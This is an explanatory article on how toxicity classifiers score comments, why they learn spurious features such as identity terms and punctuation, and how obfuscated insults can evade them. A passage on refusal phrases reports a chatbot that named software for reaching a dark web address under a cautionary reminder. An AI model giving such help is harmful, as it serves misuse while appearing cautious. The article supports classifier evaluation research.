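# Spurious features and adversarial obfuscation in toxicity classifiers

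## What a toxicity classifier does with a comment

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores a piece of text for how rude, insulting, threatening or hateful it is. News sites, forums and social networks use these models to sort comments that arrive faster than moderators can read them, and researchers use them to measure abuse in large collections of text. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Toxicity classifiers give some harmless comments high scores because of a word or symbol that carries no abuse, and they give some abusive comments low scores because the writer misspelled or disguised the insult.

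### From text to tokens

A model computes with numbers, so the first step is to split a comment such as "You naïve idiots" into tokens and give each token its number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte.

| Unit | "You naïve idiots" after splitting | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Word | You / naïve / idiots | 3 |
| Subword | You / naïve / idiot / s | 4 |
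| Character | Y / o / u / space / n / a / ï / v / e / space / i / d / i / o / t / s | 16 |
| Byte | 89 / 111 / 117 / 32 / 110 / 97 / 195 / 175 / 118 / 101 / 32 / 105 / 100 / 105 / 111 / 116 / 115 | 17 |

A word vocabulary is a fixed list, and any word missing from it, including a typing error such as "idiotts", typically becomes a single "unknown" token, so the insult is lost. Subword vocabularies avoid this by keeping common words whole and building rare ones out of pieces. The table shows only one plausible split, since each subword tokeniser learns its pieces from its own training text. Character vocabularies produce few unknown tokens, but the sequences are long and the model has to learn which strings of letters form insults. Bytes are the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte and "ï" takes two (195 and 175), so the last row is one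 token longer than the row above it.

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained the same simple models on Wikipedia comments, first using short runs of words and then short runs of characters. The character versions ranked comments better in every pairing. The researchers suspected that these versions coped better with spelling variation, which is very common in online expletives, but they did not test that explanation separately.

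### From tokens to a score

An older type of classifier treats a comment as a bag of counts. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, counted runs of one, two and three words in each tweet, gave more weight to runs that are rare elsewhere, and added measures such as the number of hashtags and the reading difficulty. Their final model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these features x by a learned weight w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

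z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In an invented example, b is −2.5, "you" adds 0.3, "naïve" adds 0.2 and "idiots" adds 3.4. The sum is 1.4, which gives a score of 0.80. Without "idiots", the sum falls to −2.0 and the score to 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until the scores on a set of labelled comments are close to their labels. It does not check whether a heavily weighted feature has anything to do with abuse.

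Newer classifiers mostly use transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise that list, layer by layer, based on the surrounding tokens. This means "idiot" can count for less in "I felt like an idiot" than in "you idiot". The last layer turns the result into a score, as in logistic regression.

The meaning of a score of 0.80 depends on the labels used to train the classifier. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people judge whether each comment was an attack. A model trained on the majority verdict estimates the chance that most people would call the comment an attack, while a model trained on the split of votes estimates the share of people who would. Perspective's score can't be interpreted so simply. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw scaled it against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment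 section, so 0.80 measures neither how severe a comment is nor how many readers would agree that it is toxic.

The site then needs a threshold, a score above which it acts on a comment. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, part of the documentation for an older version of the news-site commenting system Talk, describes one process. The default threshold was 0.8, and a writer whose comment exceeded it got a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version scored below 0.8, it was posted as normal. Otherwise it went to a human moderator, who saw the score and decided. Vuukle's *auto moderation* describes one setting that holds high-scoring comments for review and another that rejects them without human review. A drawback of Talk's warning was that a writer could get below the threshold by spelling an insult differently instead of removing it.

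### What the labels record

A classifier learns what its labellers marked, and the labellers of the main English datasets answered different questions.

The Wikipedia data come from talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. The workers found either in only 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen comments, too few to train on, so the researchers added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. The workers found attacks or harassment in 16.9% of these. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

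Civil Comments is much larger. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes its comments as coming from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers rate 1,804,875 of them as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The dataset stores the share of raters who found each comment toxic, which researchers usually convert to a yes-or-no label using a threshold of one half. Borkan and colleagues counted 8% of the comments as toxic.

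Davidson and colleagues collected only tweets that contained at least one term from a list of terms internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three people sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive language or neither. The public file has 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% are hateful, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither, according to *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors.

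Toxicity and hate speech are different categories. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members. "You naïve idiots" is a personal attack under the Wikipedia question and very likely toxic on the Civil Comments scale, but it names no group, so a detector trained on the Davidson tweets should not call it hateful. *HateCheck* merged the "offensive" tweets into the non-hateful class before training on them. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that used Perspective's toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the mismatch.

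### Counting the errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa, a widely used transformer, on 20,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on another 4,000. They then compared two methods of explaining its scores.

| | Flagged by the model | Passed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic by its label | 196 | 120 |
| Harmless by its label | 118 | 3,566 |

The model produced 118 false positives, which are harmless comments that it flagged, and 120 false negatives, which are toxic comments that it did not flag. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 196 of 314, or 62%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, here 196 of 316, also 62%. Many papers combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.62 here.

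Accuracy, the share of all 4,000 comments that the model sorted correctly, was 94%. This is far higher than 62%, but a program that passed every comment would have scored 92%, because 3,684 of them were harmless. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had a similar gap, with precision and recall of 0.91 and 0.90 overall but 0.44 and 0.61 for the hate speech class.

The model missed 38% of the toxic comments and flagged 3.2% of the harmless ones. Dhara and Sheth conclude that it leans neither towards over-flagging nor towards under-detecting, but they base this on the near-equal error counts, 118 and 120, rather than on the rates. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common toxic comments are on a site. If these rates carried over, which is not guaranteed, to a site where 1% of comments are toxic, roughly the level in the random Wikipedia sample, then 10,000 comments would produce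 62 correct flags and about 317 wrong ones, so about one flag in six would be right.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. Raising it usually increases precision and lowers recall. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of toxic comments caught against the share of harmless ones flagged at each threshold. Borkan and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one. Dhara and Sheth's model reached 0.937. AUC doesn't account for how rare toxic comments are, so a moderation queue can be full of harmless comments even when AUC is high.

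The human labels used to test a classifier also contain some errors. When Davidson and colleagues reviewed their model's mistakes, they found tweets that the human coders had apparently mislabeled, probably by skimming for offensive words.

### What is in use, and the end of Perspective

Automated moderation is now routine. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that many platforms were rapidly adopting it in the first weeks of the pandemic, and Whitelaw, in *Why newsrooms are taking comments seriously again*, mentions that the Financial Times uses automated tools on the comments under its articles. It is harder to say which kind of model these tools use, because most of the evidence concerns single products.

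Dedicated classifiers remain available. Hartmann and colleagues name Detoxify as the most used open alternative to Perspective. It was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. The newer option is an LLM moderator, a large language model prompted or fine-tuned to judge whether a text breaks a policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are examples with downloadable weights. The user writes the policy into the prompt, so the same model can enforce stricter rules on one site than on another.

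Discourse, a program for running online forums, has moved from a toxicity classifier to language models. *Discourse AI* describes how the software used Detoxify to flag posts that scored above a threshold. In a later reply in the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the supplier says its customers use a language model to triage posts instead. It argues that this can do everything Perspective does and adapt to each community, though it is assessing its own product. When a user asked in the same thread what should replace Perspective, Falco (2026) again recommended the AI tools.

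Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, cites lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. News sites will need another supplier, but the closure is a worse problem for research, which often uses Perspective as an instrument. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of the 223 they sorted by use, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter the training text of language models, and 61 used it to grade what language models write.

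Perspective scores were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers had scored by September 2020. When they repeated the scoring in February 2023, the number of openings rated toxic fell by nearly half, from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark, and one model rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same outputs.

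They could discover this only because the service was still running. After it closes, nobody can rescore old texts to find out whether two papers' results differ because of the texts or because of the version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a fixed point of comparison. The archive will be less useful for studying disguised insults, because such a test compares a comment's score with the score of an altered copy, and the archive has no scores for copies written later. Hartmann and colleagues argue for publicly governed tools, and they concede that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw documented it so well. Outsiders know much less about its closed competitors.

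### Two different failures

In Dhara and Sheth's test, the false positives were mostly political or emotional comments with strong wording but no harassment, and the false negatives were indirect or rhetorical abuse. Their table gives the number of these mistakes but not the reasons for them. Two separate faults can cause them.

A toxicity classifier can make mistakes by reacting to spurious features. A spurious feature is a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but does not make a comment toxic or harmless, such as a punctuation mark that happened to be common in abusive comments. Such a feature can push a polite comment over the toxicity threshold. A feature that was common in harmless comments can also lower the score of an insult.

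A classifier can also miss features that should matter. Obfuscation means changing how abusive text is written so that people still understand it but a classifier scores it lower. In the invented example above, the word "idiots" supplied nearly all of the score. If that word is respelled in a way that a word-level model does not recognise, the model can use only "you" and "naïve". A test set of ordinary comments may contain few such respellings, and if so, recall on that set is a poor measure of how well the model would detect abuse by writers trying to evade it.

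## How irrelevant words and symbols become predictors

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that a research team or company selected and labelled, then scores comments from everyone who posts on a site. Spurious features arise because these two groups of comments differ. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls such features artifacts and defines them by comparing two distributions. D is the distribution the training comments came from, including any peculiarities of the collection method. D* is the distribution the task is about, such as all the comments that readers will write under a newspaper's articles. For any property of a comment x, such as containing "!!!", f(x) equals 1 if x has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the toxicity label in D but not in D*.

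Nobody can observe D* directly. The closest practical substitute, they suggest, would be a random sample from the setting where the classifier will be used, labeled by well-trained annotators. Toxicity datasets are rarely built this way.

### Searching for abuse

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six frequently cited datasets and found that none was purely random. Abuse is as scarce on Twitter as on Wikipedia, making up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets by one estimate they cite. Some dataset builders, including Wulczyn and colleagues, added likely abuse to a near-random sample. Others chose search terms or pages on topics that attract abuse, which biased the data much more.

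The clearest case is a set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. It was by far the most used dataset in the field when Wiegand and colleagues wrote. The search terms brought in many tweets about women as football commentators, many of them sexist. As a result, "commentator", "announcer", "football" and "sport" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets, and all four were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse. In a Twitter dataset sampled almost at random, the top ten were all slurs, swear words or insults such as "idiot".

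Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were wrong.

Training on one part of a dataset and testing on the rest, as researchers usually do, would have missed this. Both parts came from the same searches, so "football" was as good a clue in the test tweets as in the training tweets. The classifier's F1, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes, was 0.80. It fell to 0.75 when the researchers deleted 25 topic words, and to 0.76 when they deleted the 17 search terms instead. On the other five datasets, the same kind of classifier scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Some of that drop may come from differences in what the labellers counted as abuse, but a classifier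 trained on Wikipedia comments still reached 0.86 on the near-random tweets.

Search terms can also lower toxicity scores. The hashtag "gamergate" was more common in the harmless tweets, so a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign that a tweet is harmless.

A classifier can also do well by learning the style and favourite subjects of a few people who wrote most of the abusive examples. In one Twitter dataset, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. Whole phrases can become predictors too if many labelled comments repeat a template.

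The six datasets differ in source as well as sampling, with text from Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and elsewhere. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the two influences by drawing both near-random and topic-based samples from each of two sources, Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments. Topic-based samples were again harder to classify. They put the difference at about one point of F1, but their tables show a larger gap. Averaged over the two classes, as Wiegand and colleagues did, it is 6.6 points for Wikipedia and 2.7 for Civil Comments. Razo and Kübler's main conclusion still holds, because switching from Wikipedia to Civil Comments under near-random sampling lowered F1 by 16 points. A team's search method is one of several things that can make D differ from D*, and it can matter less than the source of the text.

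### Measuring the association

Suppose that 10% of the comments in a training set are toxic, and that "!!!" occurs in 400 comments, of which 80 are toxic. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure behind the word lists above, compares the share of toxic comments among those that contain a token with the share in the whole set:

PMI = log₂( p̂(toxic | token) / p̂(toxic) ) = log₂(0.20 / 0.10) = 1 bit

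A PMI of 0 means that comments with the token are toxic as often as average, and each additional bit doubles that rate. Here, comments with "!!!" are toxic twice as often as average.

PMI takes no account of how many comments the figure rests on. A word that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, gets 3.3 bits and outranks "!!!". Researchers usually deal with this by dropping words below some arbitrary number of occurrences. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic instead:

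z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of comments with the token, p̂ is the share of them that are toxic, and p₀ is the share to expect if the token carried no information. The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly how far p̂ would stray from p₀ by luck. For "!!!" this gives

z = (0.20 − 0.10) / √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.10 / 0.015 ≈ 6.7

Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one half for tasks with two labels and one third for tasks with three, because they assume that a single token should leave every label equally likely. With p₀ = 0.5 here, z would be −12, and "!!!" would wrongly look like a strong sign of a harmless comment. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that Gardner and colleagues' argument works just as well if it only requires the token and the label to be independent. The right p₀ is then the overall share of toxic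 comments, 0.10.

The next table applies both measures to four invented tokens in the same training set.

| Token | Comments with it | Toxic | Share toxic | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "!!!" | 400 | 80 | 20% | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| "umbrella" | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| "the" | 40,000 | 4,800 | 12% | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| "idiot" | 400 | 320 | 80% | 3.0 | 46.7 |

"Umbrella" has the same PMI as "!!!", but two of the ten comments containing it are toxic, which could easily be chance. "The" is only slightly more common in toxic comments, but it occurs so often that chance is a very poor explanation. "Idiot" scores highest on both measures. Neither formula distinguishes words that make a comment toxic from words that just happen to appear more often in toxic comments.

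Even slight correlations between common words and labels affect models. Gardner and colleagues ran their test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The words with the highest z for the "neither" label were "for" and "to". They then gave a trained model single words as input. Words with a high z for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-z words. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in a full sentence may differ.

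### Coincidence and bias

Some tokens would correlate with toxicity even in a perfectly random sample. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, attribute this to vocabularies being large relative to datasets. If 10% of all comments are toxic and a word unrelated to abuse occurs in five comments, the chance that at least three of those five are toxic is about 0.9%. A vocabulary with 10,000 such words would therefore contain about 86 that appear mostly in toxic comments, and the training data would give a classifier no way to distinguish these accidental correlations from real ones.

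The same arithmetic applies to the z-test. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, and at the usual 1% significance level about 280 would pass by chance. They therefore divided the 1% by the number of words. This standard safeguard, called the Bonferroni correction, raises the required z to about 5, which "!!!" would still exceed.

Collecting more comments gradually cures coincidences, since the share of toxic comments for an irrelevant word settles towards 10% as the word turns up more often. It doesn't cure biased collection. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose half of the comments that contain some word are toxic and half are harmless, and the collector throws away each harmless one with probability r. The toxic half stays whole and the harmless half shrinks to (1 − r)/2, so the share of toxic comments in the finished dataset is

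(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5 the share is two thirds, however many comments the collector gathers. Searching for football tweets in places known for sexism has much the same result, though real collectors don't throw comments away like this. The z-statistic grows with the square root of n. If four times as many comments contained "!!!" and 20% of them were still toxic, its z would double to 13.3. A larger dataset from the same biased process therefore contains more artifacts that are statistically detectable.

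### Is "idiot" spurious too?

Gardner and colleagues go further than most in arguing that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in any task that requires understanding language. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It occurs mostly in positive reviews, but a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. In their view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers choose the word, not whether a model understands reviews. They accept that using it makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately.

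By this standard, "idiot" is as spurious as "!!!". Eisenstein disagrees, and uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" to explain why. Suppose that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. A group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one for whom "amazing" is a negative word. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't affect the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. A label is "counterfactually invariant" to part of a text if changing only that part never changes the correct label. Eisenstein argues that efforts to remove artifacts should focus on features that correlate with the label even though the label is invariant to them.

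Eisenstein shows how far the two standards diverge with a toy grammar whose sentences have a subject, a linking phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. A number α controls whether people who mention pizza tend to like it, and the chance that a pizza sentence is positive is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6, that chance is 80%, so "pizza" predicts positive sentiment without causing it. At least one of the other two parts, the adjective or the linking phrase, will also predict sentiment unless people negate exactly half of their positive sentences and exactly half of their negative ones. Nearly every real dataset will therefore fail Gardner and colleagues' standard, even if its collection was unbiased.

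The toy grammar also produces the opposite case, in which a word affects the label without correlating with it. When the negation is perfectly balanced, neither the adjective nor the linking phrase predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation alone doesn't make it spurious, and that someone who knows the task has to decide which features should count.

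*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that never affect the label from features that sometimes do, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The word "not" is an obvious candidate for the second kind, since it indicates little about toxicity on its own but changes the meaning of "you are an idiot" when added to it.

Eisenstein's standard is more useful for moderation. "You idiot!!!" is still an insult without the exclamation marks, but usually not if "genius" replaces "idiot". A classifier that gave no weight to "idiot" would miss most of the abuse it is meant to catch. Gardner and colleagues' argument explains a different error, the false positive on "I felt like an idiot", where the classifier should give "idiot" some weight but give the rest of the sentence more.

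Eisenstein's swap test also covers a case that comparing D with D* misses. Abusive writers on a real site may well use more exclamation marks than others do. If so, "!!!" correlates with toxicity in both D and D*, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition would not count it as an artifact. Someone who comments "Great article!!!" would still have reason to complain about a higher toxicity score.

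### What happens when the token changes

A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two ways to check. In an invariance test, researchers change something that ought to be irrelevant and check whether the prediction changes. In a sensitivity test, they make the smallest change that ought to reverse the label and check whether the prediction reverses too.

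Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a version of the invariance test on the Davidson tweets. They trained BERT, an early, widely used transformer, on 5,000 of the tweets and identified suspicious tokens using attribution scores, which estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction. They then replaced each suspicious token with a blank placeholder in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the prediction changed.

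| Hidden token | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
| "the" | 12.7% |
| "is" | 12.5% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| A random token | 1.8% |

Hiding an exclamation mark changed the prediction about four times as often as hiding a random token, and hiding "the" did so about seven times as often. Neither token has an obvious connection to whether a tweet is offensive. PMI and the z-statistic had also ranked "the", "is" and "trash" highly, so these words are associated with the labels in the dataset and also affect the model's predictions.

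The figures for "white" and "you" are harder to interpret. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat "white" and "trash" as seemingly irrelevant, but together they form a derogatory phrase for poor white people. If many of the tweets with "white" used that phrase, hiding the word removed half of an insult, and some of the changed predictions were reasonable. "You" is also relevant, since it often distinguishes an attack on the person being addressed from a remark about somebody absent. A person still has to decide whether the model should have used a token, because a changed prediction shows only that it did.

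Sometimes the spurious feature is a combination of words. In *ToxCCIn*, Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that scores every token in a comment and uses the highest score as the comment's score. Trained mostly on Civil Comments, it wrongly flagged the sentence "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man," in which "brown" had the highest score, 0.527. The researchers then changed one word at a time.

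| Change to the sentence | Score of "brown" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.527 |
| "suspect" becomes "mom" | 0.141 |
| "suspect" becomes "girl" | 0.334 |
| "suspect" becomes "prisoner" | 0.717 |
| "suspect" becomes "scammer" | 0.972 |
| "never" removed | 0.762 |

"Brown" had the highest toxicity score of any token in every version of the sentence, but that score ranged from 0.141 to 0.972 depending on a noun several words away. None of the versions is abusive. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned an association between the adjective and the noun in that position. A count of toxic comments containing "brown" could easily miss this, because PMI and z treat each token separately. The example is a single sentence, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

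The same classifier gave a score of 0.979 to "nt", part of the misspelling "magnificient" in a comment about a politician. The researchers attribute this to "nt" also ending "ignorant" and "arrogant", which are common in toxic comments. When a classifier uses subword tokens, a harmless typo can cause it to score a word ending more or less on its own.

The errors that drew the most attention involve words for groups of people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Because people often used words like "gay" as insults, these words appeared disproportionately often in the training comments labelled toxic, and the classifier learned to treat them as signs of toxicity wherever they appeared.

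Wiegand and colleagues found an extreme case in a dataset that Warner and Hirschberg published in 2012. Almost 80% of its 256 mentions of the word "Jew" occurred in abusive posts, while 14.3% of all its posts were abusive. The formulas above give a PMI of about 2.5 bits and a z of roughly 30. In both cases, the targets of the abuse are the people most likely to have their comments flagged, since they have the most reason to mention their own group. Wiegand and colleagues' football example suggests that identity terms are the most harmful instance of a general problem with how researchers collect examples of abuse.

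### Do larger language models escape?

Most of these results come from word-based classifiers or from BERT. Newer models are trained on far more text before they are fine-tuned on a moderation dataset, which might make them less likely to rely on an irrelevant date or punctuation mark. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested this with LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a language model by freezing its existing weights and training a small number of added ones. They used tasks unrelated to toxicity, involving film reviews, financial text, commonsense questions and short biographies.

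In one experiment, the researchers inserted a single date into every training text of one class and into none of the others. They then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. A model trained without the inserted dates had split the texts 14,003 to 10,997. The model assigned 24,686 texts (about 99%) to the first class when that class had contained the date in training, and 24,488 (about 98%) to the second class when the date had been there instead.

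Further experiments used more inserted tokens in only half of the training texts. The researchers compared accuracy on test texts with the same pattern of insertions and on clean ones. A wide gap means that the model relied on the inserted tokens. They conclude that larger models and longer training don't solve the problem, but their results are more mixed. On film reviews, with the smallest number of added weights, the gap was 20.1 percentage points for a model with 22 million parameters and just under 1 point for one with 8 billion. A model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points, so size alone doesn't guarantee a small gap, but that is one result from a different family of models. Training the smallest model for 30,000 steps instead of 500 cut its gap from 20.1 to 5.3 points.

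It made little difference where the inserted tokens were placed or whether they were dates, country names or leftover web-page code. Each token occurred in only one class, so its presence always identified that class. Real spurious features are usually much weaker. In the worked example above, four out of five comments with "!!!" were harmless, and a model that already recognizes insults has less to gain from such a feature. The experiments show that a modern language model will learn to rely on an irrelevant feature when fine-tuning rewards it, which is a reason to check any LLM moderator fine-tuned on labelled comments. They don't measure how often this happens with real moderation data. An LLM moderator that works only from a written policy doesn't go through this fine-tuning, so any spurious features it has must come from its earlier training or from the wording of the policy.

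## Phrases memorised from the training data

A memorised phrase is a string or template that the training data repeat, often because a program or one persistent user posted it, and its presence alone changes the classifier's score. It is more specific than the exclamation marks and common words discussed above, which appear in thousands of unrelated comments. Its separate words can be uninformative. For example, the word "talk" is a weak clue in comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, but a fixed message containing it that software has posted a thousand times, always harmlessly, is a very reliable one.

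Transformers can learn clues that depend on a combination of words. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) inserted invented marker words into sentences from film reviews. A single marker left the label unchanged, but certain pairs determined it regardless of the sentence's content. A BERT model trained on this data correctly classified every sentence containing such a pair.

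### What would count as proof

In real data, where nobody has planted the phrase, researchers can test whether a model has memorised it by rewording it while keeping its meaning. Rewording removes the phrase's effect on the score if the model learned the exact string, but should change the effect little if the model learned something general about abuse. Researchers can also delete the copies of the phrase from the training data, retrain the model and score the same test comments again. This takes several training runs because scores vary by chance, and the smaller training set can itself lower scores.

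A correct score on a familiar comment proves nothing, because a model that had never seen the comment might have got it right too.

A rewording test has confirmed one case, in film reviews. At least 12% of the reviews in a popular dataset contain a rating such as "3 out of 10". Ebert and colleagues cite earlier work by Ross, Marasović and Peters, who edited these phrases and showed that models depended on them. A rating does at least state the reviewer's opinion. In the two toxicity cases that follow, the researchers ran neither test on the phrase.

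### The "redirect talk:" template

Ebert and colleagues also trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues had collected. About 10% of the comments in their version were toxic, and the model reached 93% accuracy. When they grouped test comments by the tokens with the highest attribution scores, one tight cluster consisted of harmless comments that all began with "redirect talk:" followed by a page title. These software-generated comments made up almost 1% of the training set and more than 1% of the test set.

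The researchers write that the model "apparently" treats the template as a strong sign of harmlessness. The hedge is appropriate, because when they inserted and masked words to see how the score changed, they used only words associated with toxicity. Their grouping method also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a model that learned the string "redirect talk:" from one that reacts to the two words anywhere in a comment. A better test would put the template in front of an insult and compare the score with that of the insult alone, then repeat the comparison with a reworded notice such as "this talk page now points to".

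Word counts had missed the template. PMI did not associate either word with the harmless label, and it had little room to do so. When 90% of comments are harmless, a word that occurs only in harmless comments gets

log₂(1.00 / 0.90) ≈ 0.15 bits

and no word can score higher, against a ceiling of 3.3 bits on the toxic side. The z-statistic doesn't have this problem: for a word in 1,000 comments, all harmless, it would be about −10.5.

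The template probably had little effect on the reported accuracy. If the model got every template comment right and these were 1% of the test set, its accuracy on everything else was 92.9% instead of 93%. A newspaper's readers are also unlikely to write "redirect talk:" under an article, so the template is unlikely to matter there either. The main problem is that about one comment in a hundred is useless for training the model to detect abuse or for testing whether it can.

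### Apologies that pass for safety

Refusal phrases could be a bigger problem, because language models keep producing them. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses 28,194 chatbot answers from a security company. Besides insults, "toxic" here covers any answer that helps with fraud, malware or other activities that OpenAI's 2023 usage policy prohibited. Of the non-toxic answers, 82% contain "I cannot" and 81% contain "I'm sorry".

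The paper gives no matching figures for the toxic answers, so readers can't tell how reliably the phrases indicate a non-toxic answer. If half of the answers are toxic and 5% of the toxic ones contain "I cannot", an answer with the phrase is non-toxic 94% of the time. That falls to 58% if 60% of the toxic answers contain it. If 82% do, the same share as among non-toxic answers, the phrase doesn't help distinguish the two.

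Cheng and colleagues give an example of this error. A user asks for a dark web address, and the chatbot names the software needed to reach it, adding "I must remind you that" doing so can be risky. A model labelled the answer non-toxic when the correct label was toxic. Cheng and colleagues attribute the error to the reminder, but they don't show what happens when it is reworded or removed. They also print a language model's reasons for labelling the same answer non-toxic, which are that its tone is cautious and it aims to inform the user. The non-toxic label could therefore just reflect a disagreement about what counts as toxic.

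For their other evidence, they deleted one block of text at a time from a different answer and measured how the prediction changed. The prediction depended on the sentence with the harmful information and little on "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". But they had trained this classifier with their own method, which gives each annotator's label a learned weight to discourage spurious features. The result suggests that a classifier can ignore the phrases, but it doesn't establish that an ordinary classifier depends on them.

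Eisenstein's swap test helps identify when a refusal phrase is spurious. "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that" is harmless because the chatbot gave no help, and it stays harmless without the apology. An apology followed by full instructions is still harmful. A classifier trained on clean refusals would have learned from few such mixed answers, which are the ones moderators most need it to catch.

### Copies in both halves of a dataset

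Researchers usually split a dataset at random, so copies of the same comment often end up in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the comments are in the training set, there is an 80% chance that the other copy of a test comment that occurs twice in the dataset is also there. If the comment occurs three times, the chance that at least one of the other copies is in the training set rises to 96%.

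Suppose that one user pasted the sarcastic remark "Someone forgot to switch his brain on today" under dozens of articles, and that labellers marked it as toxic. Suppose also that a classifier is poor at sarcasm. Its test set contains 50 copies of the remark and 1,000 other comments, 100 of them toxic. Among those other comments, the classifier catches 50 of the 100 toxic ones and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones.

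| Test comments | Toxic, caught | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 others | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| With the 50 copies, after training on the remark | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.67 |
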